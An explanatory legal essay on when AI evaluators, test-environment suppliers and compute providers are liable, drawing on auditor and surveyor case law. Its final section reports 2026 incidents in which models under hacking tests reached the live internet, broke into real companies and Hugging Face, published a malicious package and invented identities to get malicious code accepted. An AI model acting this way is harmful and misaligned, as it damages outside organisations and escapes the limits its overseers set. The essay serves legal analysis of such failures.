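# Legal liability of third-party AI evaluators and compute providers

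## Who are the parties, and what does it mean to be liable?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Third-party evaluators test those models or examine the developer's safety practices from outside, and compute providers supply the chips, data centres or cloud services on which the models are trained and run. Liability is the legal duty to answer for a harm or a broken rule, usually by paying money. When an AI system injures someone or brings down a network, the developer is the obvious defendant, but an evaluator may have vouched for the system, and a compute provider may have kept running it after a warning. Whether either of them is liable depends on contract, statute and tort (the law of civil wrongs, under which a victim can sue someone with whom they have no contract).

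Courts have settled little of this so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. Outsiders struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, partly because developers do not publish everything about how they manage risk, and several companies have usually contributed to the harm. Knowledge is also divided among the parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that deployers, the businesses that put a model to work in a product, customise it for the setting where harm occurs but often have less technical ability than the developer. Users understand their own purposes best but may not know how the model fails. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a pending case, *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, as a test of how laws written for human conduct apply to breaches by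 a company's models and agents.

### What each party can know, control and halt

The developer has the most power in every respect. It holds the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the training data and the incident records. It designs the safeguards, picks the release date and decides what the other parties may see. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), citing earlier research, reports that developers choose who gets access to a model and in what form, and that people who probe models risk losing that access or receiving legal threats.

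An evaluator under contract, such as METR or Apollo Research, sees what the developer agrees to show. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, sorts this work into confirmation (re-running the developer's tests or checking its reasoning), robustness (applying the evaluator's own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards) and supplementation (lending a specialist, such as a biologist, to the developer's team). Its members favour giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. On the forum LessWrong, Buck distinguishes generating facts, such as by running a hacking test, from analysing evidence, such as by judging whether a developer's safety argument holds up. This distinction is more useful for liability because a careless test can do damage by itself, whereas a careless analysis does damage only when somebody acts on it.

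An auditor is an evaluator that checks a developer against a stated standard, law or published framework and reports the result. If a statute requires the audit, the auditor can have a legal right to access instead of relying on the developer's goodwill. Some bills would have governments license auditors as independent verification organisations. Government institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release, so far mostly by agreement with the developers.

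*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws on nine regimes in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance to consider whether public bodies or private auditors should evaluate AI systems. An auditor chosen by its client can expand quickly but has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be chosen again. A public body is more independent and can obtain security clearances, but is slow to move its resources. The paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in tests that need deep access to a model, and that private firms carry out most governance and security audits under public oversight. Its ratings describe idealised types of auditor, and the study did not measure how well any regime worked.

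The supplier of test environments gets less attention. It builds the sealed computers, mock networks and practice tasks in which a model acts during a test. It may never see the model, but it knows, or ought to know, which connections lead outside the test environment.

Compute providers can stop a customer's work but have limited knowledge of it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that the law should use them to secure infrastructure, keep records, verify customers' activities and enforce rules. From information they mostly hold already, and without reading confidential data, providers can tell whether a customer is training a large model or only running one, and how much computing power the job has used. They cannot tell from this information what the model is for. A model host also serves the model itself, answering requests on its own machines. If the weights are public, the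 host can stop its own service but cannot recall other people's copies.

| Party | Can know | Can control | Can halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Training data, weights, internal tests, incidents | Design, safeguards, outsiders' access, release | Training, release and its own service; not public copies of the weights |
| Evaluator under contract | What the developer agrees to disclose, often only outputs | Its own methods and conduct | Its own tests and its endorsement |
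| Auditor under a legal mandate | What the statute entitles it to see | Its procedures and its finding | Its endorsement; a regulator may act on an adverse finding |
| Government testing institute | What the developer agrees to share, plus government expertise | Its own tests | Its own tests; it can alert other authorities |
| Supplier of test environments | How the environment works and what it connects to | Isolation, tools, passwords, logs | The environment, if the supplier operates it |
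| Compute provider | Customer, type of workload, computing power used | Physical and network security, terms of service | The customer's account or workload |
| Model host | Which models it serves, traffic and, under some contracts, content | Filters, usage limits, settings | The service on its own machines |

Contracts change these entries. A provider that has promised not to look at a customer's data knows less than its equipment would allow. An evaluator who works in the developer's office on a company laptop knows much more than one who can only log in to the public service.

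### How far an outside assessment reaches

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what outside assessors do. Many of its co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in the market they hope to see, but they describe its present state unflatteringly. As of December 2025 most evaluators had black-box access, meaning they could only send inputs to a model and read the outputs. They rarely got access more than a few weeks before release. Confidential contracts, negotiated one by one, set the terms. Providers sometimes substituted a weaker version of a model when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluator, so the results of even a careful test might not apply to the version the public was using.

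The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in an audit. It describes its cost figures as loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | Still undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, some reasoning traces, limited internal documents | Intentional concealment, undisclosed systems, gaps between paperwork and practice |
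| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial view of the model's workings, training-log samples, safety documents, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; with AAL-4, several million dollars a year | Full access to models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Compromised monitoring equipment, collusion among several parties |
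| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion |

Only AAL-1 was in use when the paper appeared. One early example was METR's review of the developer Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

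The levels could become evidence of a legal standard, though they are not one themselves. An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it and could not find a secret training run. Missing such a run would be much harder to excuse at AAL-3, where the auditor is supposed to have continuous visibility into major training runs. Stating the level in the report therefore protects readers from trusting the report too much and the auditor from blame for work it never agreed to do.

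### Four routes to liability

The simplest claim is for breach of contract. Suppose an evaluator promises to keep a developer's unreleased safety documents on a secured machine, but copies them to an ordinary laptop and loses the laptop. The developer can sue for breach, often without proving that the evaluator was careless. Other people harmed by the leak generally cannot sue for breach of contract, because the evaluator did not make the promise to them.

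A defendant can be liable in negligence to someone it has never dealt with. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused damage of a kind the law compensates. Suppose a supplier describes a test environment as sealed but has left one internet connection open, and a model under test uses it to wipe a clinic's appointment records. The clinic must show that the supplier owed care to outsiders like the clinic (duty), that a reasonable supplier would have found the open connection (breach), that the records would have survived had it been closed (causation), and that the clinic suffered a loss the law compensates (damage). The supplier will probably contest duty most strongly, since it had no dealings with the clinic.

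Opacity makes fault harder to prove, though opinions differ on how much. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior argues that courts don't always need to look inside the system, because a judge can infer fault from an event such as an autonomous car running a red light. This works well when one company is responsible for the car. In the clinic's case, a judge could infer that somebody was probably careless, but not whether it was the supplier, the evaluator or the developer.

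Under product liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 2026, extends this strict liability to software and components. If a drug-dosing program contains another company's model and a defect in the model leads to an overdose, the patient may have a claim against both companies. American law may be less favorable to claimants. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable if they regard AI as socially useful, which would leave claimants to prove negligence while the norms of reasonable care are still forming.

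Finally, a statute may penalize breaking one of its rules, whether or not anyone is hurt. Under the EU's AI Act, a regulator can fine a company that fails to disclose certain interactions with AI, such as those with a chatbot that passes for a human agent. The fine goes into public funds. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that a downstream company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under the Act and takes on a provider's obligations. Statutes that are not specific to AI can also apply. More than a dozen US state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents under test broke into another company's systems. Axios reads the request as a sign of possible scrutiny under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime law.

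Losing a licence is a different sanction from paying damages, though the same mistake can lead to both. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body for AI auditors modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines the auditors of listed American companies. Such a body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, ending its right to do certain work, but this would not compensate the victim of a bad audit. Damages would, though they may leave a careless auditor in business.

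### When several parties share the blame

Suppose the clinic's loss is $10 million, and a court finds the developer 70% at fault, the evaluator 20% and the compute provider 10%. If each owes only its own share and the developer is bankrupt, the clinic recovers $3 million. Joint and several liability lets the clinic collect the whole $10 million from any one of them, so the compute provider may have to pay ten times its share. It can then bring a claim for contribution to recover the others' shares, but its claim against a bankrupt developer may be worth very little. The rule moves the risk of a defendant's insolvency from the victim to the remaining defendants. Many American states have limited the rule.

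An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover losses or claims that fall on another. A developer might promise to reimburse its evaluator for any lawsuit arising from a test. The victim can still sue the evaluator. The promise only changes who bears the cost afterwards, and it protects the evaluator only to the extent that the developer can pay. Immunity goes further and bars the lawsuit itself, even against a party at fault, with stated exceptions. The victim then bears the loss unless someone else is liable.

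### Why the division of the loss matters

Liability compensates people for harm, and it also changes what companies do beforehand. For example, a $50,000 check on a test environment might lower the chance of a $20 million accident by one percentage point. That prevents $200,000 of expected loss, so the check is worth its cost. A supplier that would bear the whole loss would save money by running the check, but one that would bear only a tenth would expect to save $20,000 and, considering money alone, would skip it.

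Brundage and colleagues warn that too much liability could lead auditors to rationally decline the riskiest systems, where independent review is most valuable. They note that auditors have far less capital than developers and could face liability out of proportion to their fees and their part in the harm. In a hypothetical case, an auditor that earns $600,000 and faces a 1-in-200 chance of a $500 million judgment has an expected loss of $2.5 million, more than four times the fee. A developer might also sue its auditor over an honest report that lowered the developer's share price.

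If a court orders an organisation with $2 million in assets to pay $500 million, the organisation goes bankrupt and its victims collect $2 million at most. A very small evaluator may therefore accept work that a large accounting or engineering firm would refuse, and the threat of a huge judgment does little to make it more careful. Insurance could help compensate victims and give evaluators more reason to be careful, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies.

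Brundage and colleagues' scheme depends partly on a clear allocation of liability, but they leave others to decide who should be liable for what. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering who holds each layer of an AI system, from the computing hardware to the records of its conduct, and making whoever controls a layer liable for its failures. This works for a failure within one layer, such as a broken lock at a data centre. It helps much less with a failure described in *Frontier AI Auditing*, in which every component passes its own test but the assembled system is still unsafe.

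## When is an evaluator liable for a wrong report?

Suppose a developer builds a model that can run industrial equipment and pays an evaluator to test the safeguards meant to stop it from overriding safety limits. After six weeks, the evaluator reports that the safeguards are adequate, but it tested only short sessions, and the safeguards fail in long ones. The developer releases the model, and a company that runs swimming pools uses it to control chemical dosing. Several hours into a session, the model overrides a limit and chlorine gas escapes. The gas injures forty people, including a woman walking past the building.

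Four parties might sue the evaluator. The developer paid for the report and now faces lawsuits and lost sales. An investor bought shares in the developer after reading the report online, and the shares have fallen. The pool company has had to close and is losing income. The woman outside has damaged lungs and had never heard of the evaluator.

No court appears to have ruled yet on an AI evaluator's liability for its report, although trial-court decisions often go unpublished and are hard to find. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* lists some of the first American tort suits over general-purpose models, such as *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*. The lead defendants in these suits are developers. Ramakrishnan expects the common law of torts to settle most liability questions until legislatures act. For evaluators, the relevant common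 law is older cases about accountants, product endorsers and ship surveyors.

The developer can sue for breach of contract, but its own conduct may count against it, because it designed the safeguards that failed and may have limited what the evaluator could test. The other three have no contract with the evaluator, so they must first show that it owed them a duty of care.

### Investors and customers who lose money

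In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified a balance sheet showing that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, had a net worth of about $1.07 million, when the company was insolvent. An employee had written $706,843 of fictitious customer debts into the ledger by hand, and a junior accountant at Touche added the figure to the total without checking it. Touche knew that Stern would show the balance sheet to lenders and supplied 32 numbered copies, but nobody told it which lenders. A finance company called Ultramares relied on one copy to make loans, and lost money when Stern went bankrupt. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576.

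In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), the New York Court of Appeals set aside a negligence verdict against the auditors. Chief Judge Cardozo accepted that a jury could find the audit careless. But he wrote that if accountants owed a duty of care to every lender who might see a certificate, one mistake could create "a liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He distinguished an earlier case in which a bean seller had asked public weighers to certify a weight and give the buyer a copy. The weighers had to compensate the buyer for a wrong certificate because informing the buyer was the whole purpose of the job.

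The decision protects only honest mistakes. Cardozo treated claiming knowledge one doesn't have as fraud, and held that accountants have a duty not to defraud creditors and investors who can be expected to see their certificate. So if the pool model's evaluator had falsely reported that it tested long sessions, the investor could sue for fraud.

New York later allowed some negligence claims by outsiders. Since 1985 a claimant has had to show that the accountant knew the particular purpose of the report, knew that the claimant was meant to rely on it, and did something that linked the two of them. Direct meetings with a lender were enough to meet the last condition, but an unsolicited phone call from a lender was not.

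Most American states follow a more generous rule, based on section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law that courts may adopt. Under section 552, someone who carelessly supplies false information for use in business is liable only to the limited group of people whom they intend to guide, or whom they know their client intends to guide. The loss must also come from the transaction the supplier had in mind or a substantially similar one. For example, an auditor who knows that a client will use an audit to get a $50,000 loan can be liable to the lender, even if nobody named the lender. An auditor who does a routine annual audit for no stated purpose is not liable to a bank that later relies on it.

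The California Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992), after Osborne Computer collapsed. The accounting firm Arthur Young had approved accounts showing a $69,000 profit for 1982. Investors sued, and their expert found more than forty deficiencies in the audit and put the true result at a loss of over $3 million. One of the firm's senior auditors had found $1.3 million of unrecorded liabilities before the report went out. The jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million for professional negligence, but the Supreme Court reversed, holding that only the client can sue an auditor for general negligence. Others can sue for negligent misrepresentation if they fall within section 552, and anyone the auditor could reasonably foresee relying on the report can sue for fraud.

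English law takes a similar position under the House of Lords' decision in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electrical company, and then took it over, relying on accounts that Touche Ross had audited. According to E-Law Resources' *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman*, a case note for students, those accounts reported a pre-tax profit of £1.3 million when Fidelity had lost more than £400,000. Under the three-part test that lawyers take from the case, the defendant must have been able to foresee the damage, the relationship between the parties must be close enough (lawyers call this proximity), and imposing a duty must be fair, just and reasonable. For careless statements that cause financial loss, the House of Lords required the maker to know the recipient and the specific purpose of the statement. Parliament required company audits so that shareholders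 could exercise their rights together at a general meeting. That purpose did not include helping someone decide whether to buy more shares, so Caparo lost even though it was already a shareholder.

New Jersey's highest court adopted a broader rule than any of these in 1983. It allowed claims by anyone the auditor should have expected to receive the accounts from the company for a proper business purpose. The state's legislature later narrowed this rule for accountants. The table applies the four rules to the pool case, assuming the developer told the evaluator beforehand that it would use the report to win the pool company's business.

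| Rule | What the claimant must show | Investor who found the report online | Pool company |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Known purpose, known party, and conduct linking the evaluator to that party | Fails | Succeeds only if the evaluator dealt with it, for example at a meeting about the report |
| Section 552, followed in California | Membership of the limited group the report was meant to guide, in the intended kind of transaction | Fails | Probably succeeds |
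| United Kingdom | A known recipient relying on the report for a specific purpose known to the evaluator | Fails | Probably succeeds |
| New Jersey in 1983 | Foreseeable receipt from the developer for a proper business purpose | Fails unless the developer supplied the report | Succeeds |

The investor might do better under American securities law. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement that a company files before selling shares to the public. If the statement is false, buyers can sue the experts who agreed to be named as having certified part of it, including anyone "whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him". An AI evaluator might fit that phrase if courts treat AI evaluation as a profession. Damages cannot exceed the buyers' losses or the size of the offering. Experts are not liable if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds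 to believe what they certified.

### Strangers who are injured

Courts are generally more willing to protect people from physical injury than from a bad investment. In 1931, Cardozo contrasted careless words with a dangerous physical object, whose maker already owed a duty of care to strangers. A safety report consists of words, but people can get hurt because of it. Two sections of the *Restatement* cover words that lead to physical injury.

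Section 311 applies to someone who carelessly gives false information on which another person reasonably acts. The person who acted can sue for any resulting physical harm, and so can a third person whom the speaker should have expected the action to endanger. The woman outside the pool therefore does not need to have read the report. She can argue that the developer reasonably relied on it in releasing the model, and that the evaluator should have expected a failure to endanger people near the equipment.

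The California Court of Appeal cited section 311 in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), a case about a magazine's seal of approval. A woman bought shoes carrying the *Good Housekeeping* seal, slipped while wearing them on a vinyl floor and was severely injured. She alleged that Hearst, the magazine's publisher, had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. The court held that a company which lends its reputation to a product for its own gain must take ordinary care in doing so. It rejected Hearst's argument that calling the shoes "good ones" was only an opinion, because Hearst had presented itself as a disinterested examiner with superior knowledge. The court also held that the seal's offer of a refund or replacement did not limit what Hearst might owe for an injury.

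The court refused to make Hearst strictly liable. It reasoned that Hearst had, at most, claimed to examine samples, and so should not be responsible for a fault in one particular pair of shoes. An evaluator is in a similar position if the developer changes the model after the evaluation, because the evaluator vouched only for the version it tested.

*Hanberry* has limits as a precedent for evaluators. The court decided only that the shopper's claim could proceed, before anyone had proved what Hearst did. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal called *Hanberry* the only reported California decision to hold a publisher liable for a product advertised in its magazine. *Hanberry* also depended on the seal's purpose, which was to persuade shoppers. An evaluator closely resembles Hearst if its approval appears in the developer's advertisements, but not if it sends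 a confidential report to the developer's safety team. In the latter case, the injured woman would have a better chance under section 324A.

Section 324A covers someone who agrees to perform a service for another and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect third persons. Testing safeguards against chemical accidents probably qualifies. If the evaluator does the work carelessly and physical harm results, it is liable to the victim in any of three situations.

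- **The careless work increased the risk.** Courts usually compare the risk with what it would have been had the evaluator done nothing. The flaw in long sessions was there before the evaluator arrived, and merely failing to notice it leaves the risk where it was. The woman's case is stronger if the evaluator advised the developer to loosen a filter, or if the developer removed a manual check because of the report.

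- **The evaluator took over a duty that the developer owed to the victim.** Suppose the developer did no testing of its own for chemical accidents and left the whole job to the evaluator. The evaluator has then arguably taken on the developer's duty to people near the equipment. If it only re-ran some of the developer's tests, or lent the developer a specialist, the duty stayed with the developer and this argument is weak.

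- **The developer or the victim relied on the evaluator's work.** The woman did not rely on anything, but the developer's reliance is enough. An email saying "we can ship, the outside testers have cleared it" would be valuable evidence for her. So would proof that the developer cancelled its own tests once it had hired the evaluator.

Most contracted evaluations today supplement a developer's own testing, so the last of these will usually be the victim's best argument.

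An English court might be less receptive. In February 1986 cracks appeared in the hull of the *Nicholas H*, a cargo ship. A surveyor from Nippon Kaiji Kyokai, a classification society (a body that inspects ships and certifies their condition), recommended permanent repairs. The owners objected to the disruption, and the surveyor then passed the ship after temporary repairs. It sank a week later with its cargo. In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords assumed that the surveyor had been careless and that the loss was foreseeable, but held by four to one that the society owed the cargo owners no duty. According to a summary on the legal database vLex, the majority rejected the argument that foreseeable physical damage is enough by itself.

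The Court of Appeal had reached the same result, mainly because international rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners. Those rules gave shipowners defences that the society would not have had, so the judges thought it unfair to impose the same duty on the society. Lord Lloyd dissented in the House of Lords. He thought the surveyor knew exactly which cargo was at risk, and that a contract between two parties did not excuse a third party's carelessness. He considered it guesswork that societies would pass on their insurance costs and upset the balance.

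*Marc Rich* would help the evaluator most against the pool company. If the gas corroded the company's equipment, it could claim from the developer under its contract, much as the cargo owners could claim from the shipowner. The woman has no contract with anybody and has lost her health, which no set of commercial rules has bargained away. Nobody died on the *Nicholas H*, and the judges did not have to decide what the society would have owed to a drowned sailor. (Later European litigation over the certifier of defective breast implants turned largely on which checks the law required of it.)

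### What counts as careless

Once there is a duty, the victim must show that a reasonable evaluator would have done better. Accountants have long had detailed professional standards. By the time of *Bily*, a standard guide to American auditing rules ran to more than 1,000 pages, and the investors' expert could go through Arthur Young's work item by item. AI evaluators have nothing comparable that the whole field accepts, so a court would have to build a standard from several kinds of evidence.

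A court would probably start with what the evaluator said it was doing. In *Hanberry*, the seal implied that someone with expertise had taken reasonable steps to examine the product. A report that calls safeguards "adequate" for industrial use implies that someone tested them in something like industrial conditions, which for a pool's dosing system means running all day. If the report had said that the evaluator tested only sessions of under thirty minutes, the woman would find it harder to prove carelessness. An evaluator with black-box access may be careless if it writes as though it had inspected the model's internal workings, though not for failing to inspect them.

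The practice of other evaluators is useful but not conclusive evidence of whether an evaluator took reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, yet the court found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo at stake. By the same reasoning, if a few thousand dollars of extra testing would have exposed the flaw in long sessions, the evaluator could not excuse itself by showing that its competitors also skipped that test.

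Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary frameworks, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, can carry legal weight as evidence of reasonable practice. That seems right, but a general risk management framework doesn't specify how long a test session should last or how many attempts to break a safeguard are enough. Each side would call experts on such details, and the experts would probably disagree.

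Hindsight makes the evaluator's position worse, because once an accident has shown that long sessions were the problem, the need for the missing test looks obvious. The California Supreme Court observed that few audits would escape criticism from someone who already knew how things turned out. An evaluator's best protection is a record, made during the evaluation, of which tests it considered, which it left out and why.

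### Causation when the developer decides

The evaluator can't release a model or hold one back, so the injured woman must prove what the developer would have done with an accurate report. If the developer would have released the model anyway, the careless report made no difference and her claim fails.

American courts generally ask whether an accurate report would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If the evidence shows a 40% chance that an accurate report would have led the developer to fix the flaw or delay the release, the injured person recovers nothing from the evaluator, even if its work was plainly careless. If the chance is 60%, the injured person can recover in full.

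The evidence will mostly be in the developer's files. A published policy of not releasing models with inadequate safeguards would help the woman, as would a history of delaying releases after bad results. Her case would be weaker if the developer had overridden an earlier warning or had announced the release date before the evaluator finished.

The trial judge in *Marc Rich* thought causation fairly clear. The surveyor could not physically stop the ship, but sailing against his advice would have put the owners' insurance and perhaps their mortgage at risk, so they would almost certainly have stayed in port. An unfavourable AI evaluation puts similar pressure on a developer only if an insurer, a customer's contract or a law makes release depend on it. The more power an evaluator has over release, the easier it is to show that its mistake caused the harm.

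Causation in *Bily* looked much weaker. Osborne's investors said they would not have invested had they known about the $3 million loss. The court doubted this because sales were growing fast and the investors expected large gains from a public offering within months. A court would be just as sceptical of the pool company if it had chosen the model mainly for its price.

An evaluator can also argue that the real cause of the harm was someone else's act after the report, as it would if a criminal had deliberately tricked the model into releasing the gas. A Mississippi court accepted a similar argument in 1987, when it cleared an auditor because the loss came from crimes committed after the audit. The argument is much weaker if the evaluator's job was to test the model's resistance to that kind of crime.

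### Would wider liability make evaluators look harder?

Lawyers call a party a gatekeeper if it can withhold an approval that helps a client reach a market. The client may gain from hiding a problem, but the gatekeeper gains only a fee, so the prospect of a large judgment should make it unwilling to ignore the problem. New Jersey's Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in 1983 when it widened auditors' liability. It expected accounting firms to set stricter standards and supervise their staff more closely, and it expected clients and their customers to bear much of the cost.

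Tuch (2025), in *Climate Disclosure and the Transformation of Gatekeeping*, describes how this works in American share offerings. Section 11 makes underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, jointly and severally liable with the company for false statements. An underwriter has a defence if it investigated reasonably, so it pays lawyers, accountants and other specialists to check the company's claims. The defence matters as much as the threat of liability, because it gives underwriters a reason to check by protecting those that investigated reasonably but missed an error.

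The California Supreme Court was unconvinced that wider liability would improve audits, and noted that nobody had shown it any data. It quoted the legal economist Fischel, who argued that the deterrent effect depends on the difference between a careful firm's chance of being liable and a careless firm's. Suppose a judgment would cost $100 million, and a careless evaluator has a 5% chance of facing one. If care cuts the chance to 1%, it saves the evaluator $4 million on average. If courts judge so harshly after an accident that even careful evaluators face a 4% chance, care saves only $1 million. A careful evaluator still expects to lose $4 million, and may prefer to leave the business.

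Because AI testing standards are so unsettled, that second situation is a real possibility. An evaluator might also respond by writing defensively, replacing "the safeguards are adequate" with "we observed no failures in 500 trials, and express no view on other conditions". Such a report may be more accurate, but if every report is a list of exclusions, developers and regulators learn little about whether to go ahead. The California Supreme Court feared that auditors would withdraw from young industries with high failure rates, and Brundage and colleagues fear a similar withdrawal from the riskiest AI systems. Frontier AI already has few experienced evaluators.

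Ramakrishnan warns that fear of lawsuits can also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, since their findings may become evidence against them. A developer with that fear has a reason to commission a narrow evaluation, or none at all, even if a careful evaluator is available.

Tuch makes a different objection, about who should be liable. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule, now suspended, that would have required large companies to hire outside experts to certify their greenhouse-gas figures. Those experts would have been liable under section 11. Tuch argues for leaving liability with the underwriters, even though they know less about emissions, because they have experience choosing specialists, supervising them and shifting risk to them. AI evaluators are also new and untested, but a developer is a poor substitute for an underwriter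 because it made the product and wants to release it.

The case for narrow liability is strongest when the claimant is an investor. The California Supreme Court pointed out that investors and lenders can protect themselves by commissioning their own audit, asking for better terms or spreading their money across several companies. The pool company could have partly protected itself too, by paying for its own test or putting an independent limit on the chlorine supply. The woman walking past had no way to protect herself, so this reason for refusing a claim does not apply to her.

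Cardozo's worry about unlimited claims still applies, because thousands of businesses may run the same model with the same flaw, and the resulting damages could exceed what an evaluator can pay or insure against. The California Supreme Court had earlier suggested that foreseeability sets tolerable limits on liability for most kinds of physical harm, which is plausible for a pair of slippery shoes but less so for a widely used model.

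The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, asked in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) whether auditors should be liable for faulty AI audits not only to their clients but also as "public fiduciaries". It left the question open. One organisation that commented, The Future Society, opposed absolute liability for auditors because that would assume they can already detect novel risks. It favoured sharing liability among developers, deployers and auditors so that each has a reason to be careful.

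## Who is liable when the test itself does the damage?

A badly run test can harm people before anyone writes a report. In 2026, several AI models broke into real companies during tests that were supposed to target imaginary ones.

Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Testers often switch off the filters that would normally block hacking requests, to measure everything the model can do. The exercise is then safe only if the model can't reach anyone else's computers.

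### The incidents of 2026

Irregular, an Israeli security company, builds test environments for several leading developers. Four developers' models reached the internet from its environments and broke into outside systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had trouble in its own tests. An internal OpenAI test reached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

| Models tested | Who built the environment | Who ran the test | Who was harmed | Who noticed | Who disclosed it |
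|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | Irregular | Irregular and Anthropic | Three organisations | Anthropic | Anthropic, 30 July |
| OpenAI's | Irregular | Irregular | The owner of a website | Irregular | OpenAI, 4 August |
| Meta's | Irregular | Irregular | One company | Irregular, by its own account | Meta, 5 August, after a press report |
| Google's | Irregular | Irregular | Three companies | Irregular, by its own account | Google, 18 September, after a reporter's inquiry |
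| Anthropic's and OpenAI's | AISI | AISI | Nobody, as far as AISI knows | AISI | AISI, early August |
| OpenAI's | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |

After OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In each incident, the prompt wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. One model attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The earliest incident dated from April, but the two victims that Anthropic managed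 to reach in late July hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's own models had broken into a real website (OpenAI, 2026). Simon Willison, a software developer who keeps a public log of such cases, quotes a Meta spokesperson blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for a similar breach, and a news report in which Google confirmed three more from May (Willison, 2026). *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports Irregular's statement that it told all four developers in late July. Google said it had not thought the hacks worth disclosing because its model did no harm and stopped each time it determined that the company was real.

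It is unclear how many separate faults there were. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the public disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its three incidents each involved a different scenario. A victim suing Irregular would want the test records to find out how many faults there were, since one overlooked setting is easier to excuse than several. *Addressing Recent Incidents* also mentions that different developers' models attacked the same web address, so the rows of the table may count one victim more than once.

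AISI had deliberately connected its models to the internet so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two exercises between 25 and 28 July. In the worst case, an Anthropic model invented identities to persuade the maintainers of a public software project to accept malicious code. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

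OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face after escaping from OpenAI's own test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. No outside evaluator's mistake contributed to the break-in. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the models spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, and the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with hacking benchmarks.

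### Does the evaluator owe strangers a duty?

The companies that the models attacked had no contract with Irregular. In New York, the leading case on what a contractor owes to outsiders is *Espinal v. Melville Snow Contractors* (2002). A woman slipped on ice in a parking lot that Melville had agreed to plough, and sued Melville. The New York Court of Appeals held that a contract with one party does not usually create a duty of care to another, but it recognised three exceptions:

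- The contractor, by working carelessly, "launches a force or instrument of harm".
- The victim relied on the contractor to keep doing its job, and suffered for it.
- The contractor has entirely taken over its client's duty to keep the place safe.

Melville won because it had ploughed as agreed and had not created the ice or made it worse. The phrase about an instrument of harm comes from a 1928 opinion by Cardozo. He refused to hold a water company liable for a warehouse that burned down when hydrant pressure was low, because the company had not started the fire, only failed to supply enough water to stop it.

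Irregular's test created the danger to the victims by connecting a hacking model to the internet, whereas the evaluator in the pool case missed a danger that was already there. Irregular could argue that leaving a connection open is only an omission, and that the developer supplied the dangerous part, the model. A court would probably reject this, because setting up a test is a positive act and the open connection was a defect in how Irregular did it. The victims would have more trouble with the other exceptions, because they were not relying on Irregular and developers had kept some responsibility for monitoring the tests.

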